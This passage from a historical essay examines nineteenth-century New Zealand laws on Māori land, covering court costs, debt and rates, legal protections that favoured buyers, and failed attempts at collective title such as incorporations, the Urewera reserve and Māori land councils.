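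The Tribunal also departed from the Crown's principle when it considered who should pay for road access to landlocked blocks at Taihape. According to the NZ Herald, the Tribunal reasoned that owners should not have had to act to keep their access, because laws imposed on them had put it at risk, not anything they had done. According to the law firm Rainey Collins, the Tribunal recommended a Crown fund to pay for access, separate from the money for settling the district's historical claims. The same reasoning would make the Crown responsible for much of the cost of title, at least for owners who had never wanted title.

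It is harder to say who was responsible for the length of the hearings. Stirling blames the eight months at Awarua on a single dissenter who used the Court to challenge a division that most people accepted. Crown Law replies that this person spoke for a hapū, and that two of the five hapū involved had rejected the division. Hiraka Te Rango, one of the owners, told the 1891 commission much the same. He added that the Court could have saved time by examining only the disputed part of the block, and Crown Law cannot explain why it did not.

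The Crown's argument is stronger on the facts, since a disagreement between hapū would have taken time to resolve under any system. But the choice of procedure still affected the cost. The historian David Armstrong told the Tribunal that people had no incentive to compromise when the Court gave them a chance to "try your luck". Officials' mistakes also added to owners' expenses. The owners at Awarua complained of heavy expenses "for nothing" because the survey office had sent a faulty plan. At Ōwhāoko the Court awarded title in 1875 on the evidence of two witnesses, and the people it left out needed a special Act of Parliament and a 113-day rehearing to get the case properly examined.

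Crown Law says the evidence is not enough to calculate how much Taihape land its owners sold to meet court-related costs, but it concedes that the land lost to survey costs, fees and interest was "considerable".

### Store credit, advances and bankruptcy

Storekeepers and money-lenders gathered at Court sittings, where they found customers who were far from their gardens and expected soon to own land they could sell. Unlike a surveyor, a storekeeper had no automatic claim on the land. He needed either a mortgage signed by the owner, which let him sell the land if the debt went unpaid, or a court judgment that he could enforce against the owner's share. He could use either under the ten-owner grants, and pressure from creditors made several owners at Heretaunga who had resisted selling give in.

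With an advance on a future sale, the lender was also the buyer. In the early 1870s the Crown gave Renata Kawepo £3,200 as a first payment for Ōtamakapua, a Taihape block of 147,325 acres, and another £1,000 for its survey and other expenses. The Court had not yet decided who owned most of the block. In 1876 Utiku Potaka, who claimed it for Ngāti Hauiti, wrote to ask McLean whether the Crown should be paying his rivals before the Court had heard the case. The Court upheld his party's claim in 1879, after a 37-day hearing. Hockly and Loader report that his lawyer, Buller, was also working for the Crown to secure the purchase, and that the Crown paid Buller £1,008 for this work.

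In the mid-1870s the government largely stopped paying advances to owners before title was decided. This kept owners from committing to sell before they knew what they owned, but it left them more dependent on credit from stores and lodging houses. Some Awarua owners urged the government to pay nothing before the partition, in case the block became "a bad and troublesome sale like Waimarino", an earlier Crown purchase. Others were running out of money at Marton and asked for help. In 1891 Hiraka requested £1,000 towards the costs of his people, Ngāti Whiti, and offered land in exchange.

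Bankruptcy law eventually weakened the 1873 rule that kept creditors away from shares held under a memorial. In 1887 a creditor won a £62 judgment against Hiraka, who was bankrupt within about a month. He did not list his land among his assets, because the rule still protected it. In 1893 the Supreme Court likewise held that the Official Assignee, who collects a bankrupt's property for the creditors, could not sell such shares.

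The creditors had meanwhile brought in the government's Native Land Purchase Department. The assignee claimed the Awarua shares of Hiraka's father, Ihakara Te Raro (who later petitioned about the Ōwhāoko survey debt), and proposed to sell them to the Crown. An official called the trust commissioner had to approve transfers of Māori land, but Chief Justice James Prendergast ruled that a bankrupt's shares could pass to the assignee without the commissioner's approval. After the ruling, an owner's shares could be sold to the government over a debt to a shopkeeper, without the owner signing a deed.

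The Court did not cause all of this debt. Hiraka's difficulties seem to have begun in February 1885, when his business partnership with George Donnelly ended, more than a year before the first Awarua hearing. Owners also borrowed for farming, trade and living expenses. But Taihape leaders were attending some of their longest hearings in these years, and the months they spent in Whanganui or Hastings kept them away from their sheep and businesses.

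### Rates

Councils set rates each year without needing the owners' agreement, and owners owed them even if nobody lived on the land or could reach it by road. Owners could not opt out of rates, though they could avoid dealing with storekeepers and sometimes with the Court.

In a volume of *Tino Rangatiratanga me te Kāwanatanga*, its report on the Te Raki (Northland) district, the Waitangi Tribunal (2025) found that councils at first had difficulty rating land with many owners and did not try. A council would have had to find dozens or hundreds of people, each responsible for a small part of the bill. As pressure to deal with Māori arrears grew, councils began to enforce the debts and rapidly increased their demands, and Māori lost land as a result.

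There was a reasonable case for charging Māori owners some rates, because roads raised the value of the land beside them whoever owned it. But the titles the Court had issued made rates unusually difficult to pay. The owner of an undivided share had few ways to raise the money, and if he paid the whole bill, he covered his relatives' shares too. In the Taihape inquiry, claimants described many cases in which councils obtained charging orders, which secured unpaid rates against the land, and some in which land was sold to clear the arrears.

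Northland Māori also had little influence over the councils that taxed them. Voting in local elections depended on paying rates, so for many decades very few of them could vote. The Tribunal found that councils generally treated Māori knowledge as irrelevant, even on matters such as where to build roads, and increasingly dictated how owners could use their land.

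## Legal protection for owners and for buyers

In 1862 Parliament gave up Crown pre-emption, the rule that was supposed to protect Māori from bad bargains. According to the Waitangi Tribunal, later land laws had to both protect owners and speed up sales. To protect owners, Parliament provided for title conditions that limited sales and for officials to check private deals. It also gave buyers titles that stayed valid even if something had gone wrong earlier, and eventually a court that could validate purchases made against the law.

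### Restrictions on alienation

Section 28 of the 1865 Act let a judge inquire whether a block should carry a restriction on alienation, a condition that forbade or limited sale. He reported his opinion to the governor. The usual wording, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Removal of Restrictions on Alienation of Native Land*, barred sales, mortgages and leases of more than 21 years "except with the consent of the Governor". Owners could live on the land, farm it or let it, but without that consent they could not borrow against it to buy stock or fences.

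The 1873 Act put a similar ban on every memorial of ownership, but buyers avoided the ban by seeking a partition. According to the Waitangi Tribunal, the main safeguard from 1878 was therefore a restriction that the Court chose to impose on a particular block. At first the decision was entirely up to the judge. From 1880 he had to consider a restriction whenever he investigated or partitioned a title. From 1888 he also had to ask whether each owner had enough other land that could not be sold, and to impose a restriction if not. Tribal leaders could ask for a restriction, but he could refuse.

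Between 1870 and 1886, more than 1,230,000 acres in the North Island came under restrictions. Restrictions could be lifted, so this figure does not show how much land Māori kept. After 1880, lifting one required an order of the governor in council, meaning the governor acting with his ministers. The five owners of Waitangi No. 1 South, 675 acres in Poverty Bay, received a restricted title in January 1889, and the governor freed the land for sale in 1890. The New Zealand Gazette notice *Removal of Restrictions on Native Land* concerns a title restricted since 1882. A majority of its owners asked for the restrictions to be removed in 1892, and the Court held an inquiry before the governor acted.

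It was reasonable to let owners request the removal of a restriction, because a permanent ban would have treated adults as wards and kept them from mortgaging the land. But a majority could include people who had already spent a buyer's advance, and their request also put at risk the protection of owners who wanted to keep the land. Ministers were not neutral either, since the government was the largest buyer. In the 1890s Parliament made removal easier by allowing the Court to cancel a restriction when only a third of the owners applied. The Native Land Act 1909 then cancelled the restrictions on every block.

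Parliament also tried to guarantee each person some land. Under the 1873 Act, district officers were to have 50 acres reserved for every man, woman and child, though the reserves could still have been sold. The Tribunal found that the government had barely carried out this scheme by the time Parliament abolished it in 1886. From 1882 a commissioner of native reserves was supposed to attend the Court and recommend restrictions for owners who were running short of land, but nobody held the post after 1884.

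### The trust commissioners

The main check on private sales was the *Native Lands Frauds Prevention Act 1870*, which allowed the governor to appoint trust commissioners for districts he chose. A commissioner had to find out whether the parties understood the deal, whether the buyer had paid, and whether the sellers had enough land left to live on. A sale was void if it was "contrary to equity and good conscience", if it broke a trust, or if any of the price came from supplying alcohol or weapons. A rule like the one on alcohol might have saved Waaka Kawatini's share of Heretaunga, because much of one dealer's account against him was for wine and spirits.

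If the commissioner was satisfied, he signed a certificate on the deed. Without it, nobody could register the deed or use it as evidence in court. Anyone who objected to his decision could appeal to the Supreme Court. On paper, this was a stronger protection than a restriction, because it applied to the particular bargain and a buyer could not finish his purchase without the certificate.

The law and the government limited what the commissioners could examine. They had no authority over the Crown's purchases, an exemption that Parliament confirmed in 1888. The Act required them to look for trusts "expressed or implied", but the government instructed them not to inquire into implied ones. Few of the ten named owners on the early grants had signed a declaration of trust, so an implied trust was usually the only kind the rest of the hapū could claim. The Act also set no minimum price. According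 to the Waitangi Tribunal, the commissioners had too few resources, and in the 1880s the native minister condemned them for "perfunctory" checks and for regularly approving prices that were too low. Parliament abolished the system in 1894.

### Crown grants and the ordinary courts

In 1877 the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge a Crown grant. Wi Parata, a Ngāti Toa leader, sued to recover land near Porirua that his people had given for a church school. Nobody had built the school, but the bishop held a Crown grant. In *Wi Parata v Bishop of Wellington*, Chief Justice Prendergast and Justice Richmond, who had chaired the Hawke's Bay commission, held that the grant was conclusive and that the courts could not inquire whether the Crown had properly extinguished customary title. People with customary claims could still go to the Native Land Court, but the ordinary courts would not hear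 them against the Crown.

The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, took a different view in *Nireaha Tamaki v Baker* (1901). It allowed a Māori claimant to sue an official who, he said, was about to sell land his people had never given up. Te Ara notes that New Zealand courts now accept customary title as part of the common law, but *Wi Parata* blocked such claims for a generation after 1877.

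### The register

Under the older system, a buyer proved his ownership with a chain of deeds reaching back to the Crown, and he could lose the land if any of them was flawed. The Land Transfer Act 1870 replaced the deeds with a public register. The Privy Council (1905) described how the register worked in *Assets Company v Mere Roihi*, a case about land near Gisborne. A registrar examined the title, cancelled the old documents and issued a certificate, which the courts had to accept as conclusive proof of ownership. The main exceptions were fraud, an earlier certificate or grant for the same land, and wrong boundaries.

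A later buyer did not have to ask how the seller had come to be registered. Even knowing that the seller held the land in trust for others did not, by itself, make the buyer guilty of fraud. Applicants for registration paid fees into an assurance fund. Under the 1885 version of the Act, people who lost land in this way and could no longer sue for it could claim money from the fund, generally within six years.

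The 1885 Act also brought land onto the register whenever an order of the Native Land Court gave someone a freehold title. The registrar did not have to check how the Court had reached its decision, so a conclusive certificate could be based on a mistake by the Court.

Robert Cooper had bought the land in the Assets case in the 1870s. The historian Bryan Gilling (2004), in *Vexatious and an Abuse of the Process of the Court*, writes that Cooper drew up deeds in his own favour and lied about having every owner's consent. Judge Rogan left his order for the Waingaromia No. 3 block unsigned, with a pencil note that it should wait for a certified plan. Cooper's interests passed to a Scottish trading firm, then to the liquidators of a failed Glasgow bank, and finally to the Assets Company of Edinburgh, which the British Parliament had created to manage the bank's property. After Rogan retired,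 Chief Judge MacDonald signed the missing orders on his behalf and backdated them. The Court's staff prepared the memorial of ownership in 1888 but dated it March 1876, nine months before the end of the inquiry it supposedly recorded.

In 1902 the Court of Appeal found for the Māori owners by two judges to one. Justice Edwards held that Rogan had no power to begin without an approved map, so everything that followed was void. Justice Williams disagreed, saying that the company had acted in good faith and that the owners had sued only when almost everyone involved in the sale was dead. He also doubted that so many people would have kept quiet for so long if Cooper had not paid them.

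In February 1903 the company offered the owners £20,000 to settle, provided the government passed a law to clear the titles. The solicitor-general approved the idea, but Cabinet refused to interfere. The company appealed, and in 1905 the Privy Council gave it all three blocks. It held that only "dishonesty of some sort" by the registered owner or its agents could overturn the title, and that the company had honestly believed in its documents. It ordered the owners to pay costs of about £5,000. The government lent them the money, then secured the loan on Mangatū No. 1, another block that only some of them owned. The incorporation that managed Mangatū spent a total of £10,492 on the litigation.

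The fund was little help to these owners. The company had been on the register for all three blocks since 1895 or earlier, so the six-year limit on claims had apparently passed by 1905. People could run out of time to claim from the fund while they were suing for their land.

There is a strong argument for the Privy Council's rule, because few people could safely buy land or lend on it if every buyer had to check the work of every earlier judge. But Gilling points out that Parliament had designed the rule for rare and isolated frauds, whereas irregular dealings in Māori land were common. At Waiohau, in the Bay of Plenty, the Court's 1878 title named only two of about 150 owners of 7,000 acres, and those two sold at once to a buyer who soon resold. In 1905 a later owner, Mrs Beale, sued to evict the Māori who still lived there. Justice Edwards thought the evidence suggested fraud, but he found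 for her, with extreme reluctance, because nobody had proved that she was dishonest. The authorities evicted the community in 1907, according to Scoop.

### The Validation Court

Many buyers never obtained registered title because they had bought undivided shares in ways that the 1873 Act forbade. In *Poaka v Ward* (1890) the Supreme Court held such purchases unlawful. In 1892 Parliament asked the judges of the Native Land Court to identify honest purchases that it might validate. The next year it passed *An Act to provide a Court for Inquiry into Purchases and Leases*, which created the Validation Court, with a judge assisted by a Māori assessor. In the Act's preamble, Parliament admitted that the land laws had been so contradictory that obeying them was "always difficult and sometimes impossible".

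The Validation Court could enforce a sale even if the law had forbidden it at the time. The buyer had to show that the sale was fair, and the judge could refuse if he found fraud or improper dealing. Māori could also apply to the court, and either House of Parliament could veto a final order. However, if a purchase was one that the court might hear, nobody could challenge it in any other court until six months after the Validation Court opened.

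A purchase in Taranaki shows why such a court was partly justified. According to the Validation Court's *The Native Land (Validation of Titles) Act, 1892* (1894), Heke Pakeke sold land to Felix McGuire in 1876 for £900. The law required Pakeke to sign before a judge or magistrate, but the district was too disturbed for that, so he signed before an interpreter and two settlers after hearing the deed read in Māori. A trust commissioner investigated and approved the sale. In 1893 two members of the Native Land Court certified it for the man who had since bought the land. It would have been hard on this later buyer to lose the land because a magistrate had not signed the deed.

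Other purchases had more serious faults. In *The Native Land (Validation of Titles) Act, 1892* (1893), Mackay reported on two blocks at Mangaohane, 53,191 acres in all. The terms of the title expressly forbade sales, but 64 of the 146 owners had sold their shares. Mackay found the deals honest and certified them. The other 82 owners kept their shares. His report did not explain why he could certify the sales despite a ban meant to prevent them.

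Chief Judge Seth-Smith had refused to sign a memorial naming four owners of Waiakake, a 4,500-acre block, because the Court's minutes showed that others had rights. Two of the four had come to the hearing with seventeen close relatives between them. Another judge, Robert Ward, agreed that a memorial had to name everyone, but decided that the clerk had used the wrong form. He proposed a different certificate in the four names alone, so that the buyer's £1,500 purchase could go through. His reasoning, printed with Mackay's report, might be right about the form, but it treated an objection about missing owners as a clerical matter.

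In *Tiffen's Case* (1893), George Barton dealt with 34 purchases in the Puhatikotiko block near Gisborne. The buyer's own lawyer admitted that someone had altered the deeds in important ways after the owners signed. Originally, some had no Māori translation, some gave no price and none described the land. On some deeds, the trust commissioner's certificate predated some of the signatures. Barton decided to judge the original bargains rather than the documents, and called his reading of the Act "bold". In his defence, he could only advise Parliament at that stage and had no power to give the buyer a title.

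Nine of the sales faced further objections. In one, reported on Papers Past, a court order had described the seller, Harawera, as eleven years old when he was about twenty-four. Barton treated the order as having no effect against the buyer and certified the sale. In another, the seller withdrew his objection after receiving £10 in front of the judge.

Barton went on to sit in the Validation Court at Gisborne. By 29 September 1894, according to its return, the court had validated purchases of 33,572 acres and made interim orders over another 27,021. The 37 applications on its list all came from settlers, companies or trustees, and none from Māori owners, although the Act allowed owners to apply.

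One applicant was Alexander Arthur, a sheep farmer who claimed the 578 acres of Whatatutu A. Paora Haupa and 24 others had held a Crown grant to this land since 1888. None of the listed objectors came to the hearing. Barton found that the grant holders had made fair contracts and understood them, cancelled their grant and gave Arthur a certificate on the register. The objectors may have stayed away because they had sold and been paid, or because they could not afford to come or saw no point. The Validation Court could cancel a Crown grant for a buyer with an unenforceable contract, but the Privy Council later doubted that private owners could attack a Crown grant at all unless the Crown joined the case.

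### Remedies for owners

Section 14 of the *Native Land Court Act 1894* allowed the Court to decide whether the owners named on a title were meant to be trustees, and to add owners it had left off. The Court could do this only if the governor and his ministers authorised it, and its order had to go before Parliament. It could not act where anyone had already lawfully sold a share. This exception protected innocent buyers, but it denied the remedy to families whose trustees had sold the land without them. Buyers who had broken the law, by contrast, could ask the Validation Court to validate deals made many years earlier.

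Some cases went the other way. In 1886 judges declared a Crown grant void because the Native Land Court had cancelled its own order without the power to do so. In *Paraone v Matthews* (1889) the courts rejected a registered title whose holders had known that they had no right to the land. Two judges of the Court of Appeal sided with the owners against the Assets Company. Parliament passed a special Act to reopen the title to Ōwhāoko. The Validation Court could not uphold a private purchase made after the Crown had announced that it was negotiating for the same land.

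Buyers had a standing court to repair their titles, while owners usually needed proof of dishonesty, a special Act or help from the Crown. But the evidence does not show that judges upheld whatever buyers had done, and cancelling a defective sale would not always have been fair, because sellers could have kept both the land and the money. The returns from 1893 and 1894 cover only the beginning of the validation system, so they do not show how often the court later refused buyers' claims.

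Time limits also favoured buyers. The government introduced the Land Titles Protection Act 1902 to stop "frivolous attack" on settlers' titles. The Act barred any new challenge to a Native Land Court order or Crown grant more than ten years old. Heke Pakeke's sale was seventeen years old when the judges certified it.

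## Collective title: the alternatives Māori sought and Parliament tried

Parliament's safeguards left the decision to sell with individual owners, and officials and judges checked the bargain afterwards. Many Māori leaders wanted the hapū to decide. They sought collective title, under which a group owns land, decides what to do with it by its own rules and can hold its members to the decision. A member has a say and a claim on the income, but cannot sell part of the land or separate it off as his own.

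Under both collective title and a list of co-owners, many people have an interest in one block, but they settle disagreements differently. If sixty of a hundred owners want to lease their block to a sheep farmer and forty do not, a group with collective title can settle the matter by vote. Under the 1873 Act, the sixty needed the other forty signatures. From 1882, however, an owner who wanted to sell needed only a partition.

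### What Māori asked for

In several districts Māori set up bodies to control land before asking for legal authority. The Tūhoe people of Te Urewera had a council called Te Whitu Tekau, "the Seventy". Te Arawa had a great committee, the Komiti Nui, at Rotorua, and the Whanganui leader Te Keepa Rangihiwinui set up a trust for tribal land. The Waitangi Tribunal finds that all these efforts failed because the Crown either refused to agree to them or undermined them. Parliament rejected Bills for tribal committees in the 1870s and early 1880s. The Native Committees Act, passed in 1883, let committees inquire into ownership and report, but nobody had to follow their reports. The 1891 commission called the Act a "hollow shell".

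In Hawke's Bay, Henare Matua led the Repudiation movement from the early 1870s. Its supporters refused to recognise the land sales of the previous few years and fought them with petitions, lawsuits and a newspaper, *Te Wananga*. They also wanted to abolish the Court. The lawsuits recovered little land, but the movement brought together people from many hapū who had the same complaint about the titles.

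The leaders of the King Country, or Rohe Pōtae, had more to bargain with. They had kept the Court out of their district, in the west of the North Island, for nearly twenty years after the Waikato war, and the government wanted to build a railway through it. Between 1883 and 1885 they reached a series of agreements with the Crown, known as Te Ōhākī Tapu. According to the New Zealand Law Society's *Waitangi Tribunal finds serious Treaty breaches in report*, the Crown promised to give effect to the Treaty in the district, and the leaders expected to go on governing their own land and communities. The Crown's negotiators also assured them that if they admitted the Court, they would receive a secure title that would help them trade and farm.

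The Court began work there in 1886 and awarded undivided shares to individuals, as it did elsewhere. By the end of the century both Māori and the Crown could see that these titles made land easy to lose and hard to develop. By 1966 Māori owned only 18 per cent of the district. Several later laws also contributed to that loss, partly by forcing the transfer of land to government boards. The district was united, had watched the Court at work elsewhere, and had something the government badly wanted, but it still could not get a different kind of title.

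Kotahitanga, the movement for Māori unity, held its first parliament at Waipatu, near Hastings, in 1892. Loveridge (1996), in *Maori Land Councils and Maori Land Boards*, a study written for the Waitangi Tribunal, describes the movement's campaign against the Court. In 1895 Kotahitanga asked landowners to boycott the Court, promising that if they were "brave and patient for one year" the government's bad laws would fail. The boycott began well but then faltered, probably partly because, under the Court's procedure, a family that kept to it risked losing its land to neighbours who did not.

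Two years later, in Queen Victoria's jubilee year, the Māori parliament petitioned her for a law forbidding any further sale of Māori land, to the Crown or anyone else, "for ever". The petitioners were willing to lease any land they could not cultivate. The law would have bound the petitioners themselves, and the owners in the invented example would have had reason to ask for the same restriction.

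### The block committees of 1886

In 1886 the native minister, John Ballance, persuaded Parliament to pass the Native Land Administration Act, which the Waitangi Tribunal considers perhaps the most promising experiment of the period. The owners of a block could elect a committee of seven to decide whether to sell or lease it, and on what terms. The committee then handed the land to a government-appointed commissioner, who carried out the committee's instructions, collected the money, deducted the costs and paid the rest to the owners. An owner who disagreed could ask the Court to partition out their interest. Private buyers could no longer deal directly with owners, although the Crown still could.

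Hardly anyone used the Act. The 1891 commission reported that owners had brought no land under it, while the historian Keith Sorrenson found a few committees and one auction. After a vigorous campaign against the Act, Parliament repealed it in August 1888 through the *Native Land Act 1888*, and buyers could again deal with owners individually.

Ballance thought he had won Māori agreement beforehand, but they had asked for hapū committees and he offered a separate committee for each block. Once a committee had handed over the land, its owners had no say in what the commissioner did. The 1891 commissioners thought Māori had objected to giving up control of ancestral land to someone who did not answer to them. Since the Act was voluntary, Māori could ignore it. The ban on private dealing gave them another reason to wait, because it kept private buyers away whether or not the owners formed a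 committee. The Act's failure is therefore weak evidence that Māori did not want to manage land together.

### Mangatū and the incorporations of 1894

The one early success came on the East Coast. In 1881 two sympathetic judges accepted a voluntary deed of trust for Mangatū No. 1, a block of about 100,000 acres, and restricted its title. The title named twelve people who were supposed to be trustees but in law owned the land absolutely, as the ten had under the 1865 Act. This became awkward for later judges. Wi Pere, who had worked with the lawyer William Rees on earlier trusts, failed to get a general law passed, but in 1893 he got a private member's Bill through Parliament for this block alone.

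The 1893 Act created the Mangatū Incorporation, the first Māori incorporation. The owners held the land in common, and a committee of seven managed it. The restriction had kept buyers out for twelve years, so the committee began with the whole block and no heavy debts.

In 1894 Parliament made incorporation available throughout the country. Under the scheme as drafted, the Court could turn the owners of a block into a body corporate, an organisation that the law treats as a single person, if a majority of them consented. The title passed to this body, which had its own seal and continued to exist when its members died. The owners nominated a committee of three to seven people, who did not have to be owners, and the Court appointed them.

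These clauses met part of the definition of collective title, since a majority could bind the rest. But the committee could sell the land with the consent of a Crown official. The Act did not require a vote of the owners or fix a required level of consent, though the governor could set one by regulation. On a committee of three, two members and the official could sell a block, and their signatures were conclusive evidence that the sale was valid. The buyer then paid the Public Trustee, a government officer, who deducted his own and the committee's expenses before paying the owners.

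The Crown had also protected its own purchases. Owners could not incorporate a block if the Crown had acquired any interest in it, so a Crown agent could prevent incorporation by buying one share, presumably until the Court had partitioned that share out. Even after incorporation, according to the Waitangi Tribunal, the Crown could keep buying interests from individuals without asking the committee. The Tribunal thinks the government may have seen incorporations partly as a convenient way to buy land, because dealing with a committee was easier than collecting signatures.

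Some owners tried incorporation. In Waikato, the owners of the Opuatia No. 3 block incorporated on 3 March 1896, and the New Zealand Gazette's *Land Leases and Native Land Court Notices* listed four candidates for their committee. The New Zealand Gazette's *Native Land Court Notices* record that Judge Mair, sitting at Mercer the next month, approved a committee for Opuatia No. 4, a block of 7,751 acres that its owners had held under a Crown grant since 1866. Incorporation was popular around Gisborne, where Rees and Pere promoted it. Elsewhere, owners were wary of an unfamiliar body, of the officials who had power over it, and of paying to set it up without knowing what it would earn. An 1897 law that let owners put land in trust with officials, as security for development loans, did even worse. Ten years later, Stout and Ngata's royal commission described it as "practically a dead-letter".

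### Te Urewera

Tūhoe negotiated the strongest arrangement. In September 1895 the premier, Richard Seddon, wrote to their representatives agreeing to a fixed boundary around their country, a local committee for each hapū's land, and a general committee whose proceedings would follow Māori custom. He also promised schools, paid road work and, if he could get them, English trout.

Seddon attached the letter to the Bill that followed. The New Zealand Parliament's *Urewera District Native Reserve* covered about 656,000 acres and barred the Native Land Court unless the governor gave it a specific task. Seven commissioners, five of them Tūhoe, would decide ownership, following hapū boundaries as far as they could. They could work from sketch plans made at the government's expense, so the owners would not start with a survey debt. Each local committee would elect a member of the General Committee,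 whose decisions would bind all the owners.

The Bill also had weaknesses. The commissioners had to record every person's name and share, so a buyer would still have a list of people whose signatures to collect. The land was "absolutely inalienable" except by lease or to the Crown, the buyer Tūhoe had most reason to fear. The government would determine by regulation what the committees could do.

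The commissioners did not begin working out who owned the land until February 1899, their decisions drew 173 appeals, and the native minister signed the final orders only in August 1907. The General Committee had the power to sell land to the Crown, but the Crown bypassed it and bought from individuals. About 75 per cent of the reserve passed out of Tūhoe ownership, mainly through Crown buying, according to the NZ Herald. The Māori Law Review (2012) reports that the inquiry's presiding officer, Judge Patrick Savage, named the "defeat of promised self-governance" as a main theme of that part of the Tribunal's report.

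Te Urewera is the best test of whether an elected committee was enough to protect land. Tūhoe had a committee, a boundary and a written promise from the premier, but no rule that in practice voided individual sales to the Crown. The government that should have enforced the committee's authority was also the buyer.

### The Māori land councils

The Crown bought some 2.7 million acres of Māori land between 1892 and 1900, so it could agree to stop buying as long as settlers could still get farms. Seddon proposed ending purchases and having public boards lease out the land that Māori were not using. He told Parliament in 1899 that he expected a million acres to become available "in a very short time".

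Māori were divided over the plan. According to the *Précis of "The Native Lands Protection and Administration Act"*, an early version would have given each district a board of five, with only two Māori members. In May 1898, most people at a national meeting at Papawai, in Wairarapa, opposed the Bill. Kotahitanga supporters wanted a Māori parliament to control the land, and Kīngitanga supporters wanted it under the Māori king. A smaller group, mostly from the East Coast, thought that only an Act of Parliament would get them anything. Opponents of the Bill collected about 10,000 signatures, and supporters of an amended version collected about 3,000.

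They also disagreed about whether owners should have to use the boards. Hone Heke, the member for Northern Maori, would accept boards only if owners chose to use them. Wi Pere, by then the member for Eastern Maori, wanted boards to take over land whose owners were "too lazy" to work it. A meeting of the Māori parliament at Rotorua in March 1900 agreed to support a land Bill in return for elected local councils for Māori communities, but did not settle whether the boards would be compulsory. Parliament made their use voluntary in the Maori Lands Administration Act 1900.

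The Act set up a land council of five to seven members for each district. At least half the members were Māori, most of them elected by local Māori. Owners could transfer land in trust to the council, which could lease or mortgage it but not sell it. At first all the owners of an unincorporated block had to sign the transfer, but from 1901 a majority was enough for blocks with many owners. The council also had to work out how much land each man, woman and child needed for a home and food, and that land, called papakāinga, could never be sold. Committees of claimants could investigate land still under custom and report on its owners, but the councils could use their powers over title only when the chief judge of the Native Land Court told them to.

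This was joint management by Māori and the Crown rather than collective title. The trustee was a council for a whole district, and a hapū that had transferred its land could influence decisions only through the council members it helped to elect. The original Act did not provide for the land's return. From 1901 owners could ask for it back when a lease ended, but the council could refuse if the land still carried a debt or a right of renewal.

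The councils started slowly. Elections took place in May 1901, but the government did not appoint the other members of the first five councils until December, and the Waikato council was not complete until March 1903. Councils had to prepare land for leasing, which could require surveys and roads, and were supposed to fund this work from their fees. By October 1905 they had collected less than £769 in total. Seddon admitted in 1904 that they lacked money for necessary expenses. In 1905 Te Heuheu Tūkino, a leader of the Tūwharetoa people, complained to a parliamentary committee that officials could hold up a council's recommendation for six months, after which it lapsed.

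Owners transferred 48,135 acres in 1902 and 50,528 in 1903, about a tenth of what Seddon had predicted. About 96 per cent of this land was in the Aotea district, which covered the south-west of the North Island. In 1905 Parliament replaced the councils with boards that had no elected members.

Stout and Ngata later wrote that the 1900 Act had been "doomed to fail", because Māori would not hand control of their land to others. Ngata had helped to arrange the compromise and had apparently doubted it from the start. Their explanation fits most districts, but the Aotea owners did come forward, and even there no land was ready to lease until 1903. Loveridge describes late appointments and a lack of money, which suggests that the councils never had a fair chance to work. The Waitangi Tribunal adds that the government gave up on them once Kotahitanga was no longer a political force.

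The new boards had three members, one of whom had to be Māori. In Northland and on the East Coast, the native minister could transfer land to them without the owners' consent if he thought the owners did not need it or it was unsuitable for them. By 1911 the boards held or administered close to a million acres, including land that owners had asked them to manage. They had as much land as Seddon had wanted, but not the elected members who were supposed to oversee it. In 1913 Parliament cut each board to two members, the judge and registrar of the Native Land Court.

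### Meetings of assembled owners

The Stout and Ngata commission, which worked from 1907 to 1909, favoured a larger role for the boards. The Native Land Act 1909 allowed private buyers back into the market, subject to a board's approval. If a block had more than ten owners, a buyer could make an offer to a meeting of assembled owners, which the board called at the request of "any person interested".

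The meeting could accept or reject an offer, put land under the board, or set up an incorporation. Its quorum was five owners, present or represented. A resolution passed if the owners voting for it held more shares than those voting against. In the invented block of a hundred equal owners, three people at a meeting of five could agree to sell land in which they owned three hundredths. The board could refuse the sale, and it had to check that the price was adequate and that nobody would become landless. An owner who voted against the sale and signed a memorial of dissent could ask the Court to partition out his share, but this remedy did not cover the ninety-five who had stayed at home.

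Ministers said these meetings restored communal control on the model of the traditional rūnanga. A Waitangi Tribunal panel disagreed, with good reason. A rūnanga could take up any matter and return to it later, whereas a meeting of assembled owners voted on a limited set of proposals and then broke up. Unless the owners incorporated, they still had no body through which to manage or farm the land together.

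Even so, the meetings hindered Crown purchasing. In 1913 Parliament let the Crown go back to buying from individuals without calling a meeting. According to the memorandum of March 1921 that Ward reproduces, buying through meetings had proved impossible. The writer may have been defending a practice already eight years old, and the difficulty may have been partly in getting scattered owners together. But the rules required only five owners and favoured whoever called the meeting. If the Crown still could not buy that way, owners who met to discuss a sale must often have been able to stop it.

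### Whether a workable form existed

Samuel Carpenter, the Crown's witness on land tenure, makes the best case that Parliament could not have been expected to do better. The modern company, whose shareholders risk only the value of their shares, dates from British legislation of the 1850s. Most businesses stayed in private hands until the end of the century, and many people distrusted companies. The wool merchant F. G. Dalgety said in 1881 that he had "a horror of them". Carpenter also thinks a company would not have solved the main problem. Directors make the decisions and members find it hard to control them, so by the time members discover mismanagement the property may be gone. Companies suited big leasehold blocks better than family farms, and the number of shareholders would still have grown with each generation.

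Carpenter is right that incorporation did not guarantee good management. But the company form, though unpopular, was already known. New Zealand had a Joint Stock Companies Act from 1860, two years before its first Native Lands Act, and in the 1880s Parliament rejected Rees and Pere's proposal for a company to hold tribal land. Directors were hard to control, but so were the ten owners under the 1865 Act, who had even fewer duties to the people they were supposed to represent. Unlike the Court's titles, a company also protected the land from being divided at a buyer's request. Someone who bought shares got votes and a claim on the profits but no piece of the land, so he could not ask a judge to divide it.

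Parliament had other models besides the trusts its members already knew. The *Native Reserves Act 1873*, passed in the same year as the memorial of ownership, made the reserves commissioner a corporation sole, an office that holds property continuously as its occupants change. He was to run each district's reserves with three assistants elected by local Māori. In 1882 Parliament let Māori owners transfer land to the Public Trustee. An 1885 Act, listed in the New Zealand Gazette's *List of Acts*, placed Presbyterian Church property with trustees and set out how they should manage it. Churches and hapū are both groups whose membership changes while their property is meant to stay.

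The two reserves schemes kept an official in charge, so they were not collective titles either. But they show that Parliament's drafters could write rules for a lasting body with elected members, and could have done so for hapū. The objection is strongest for 1862 and 1865, when the company was new and Parliament had little experience of the Court's titles. By 1886 Parliament had twenty years of experience, and in the preamble to its *Native Equitable Owners Act 1886* it accepted that many people named as absolute owners under the 1865 Act "were only intended to be clothed with title as trustees". The Act let the Court add the other members of the hapū to the title, with restrictions on sale, but as co-owners with shares of their own. It did not keep the trust and make the trustees accountable to the group.

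## Succession and fragmentation

Owners whom the Court added to titles under the 1886 Act passed their shares to their heirs, as all other owners did. Inheritance left the land in Māori ownership but fragmented the titles. With each generation there were more owners with smaller shares, until many blocks had more owners than anyone could bring to a meeting or even trace.

### The Papakura judgment

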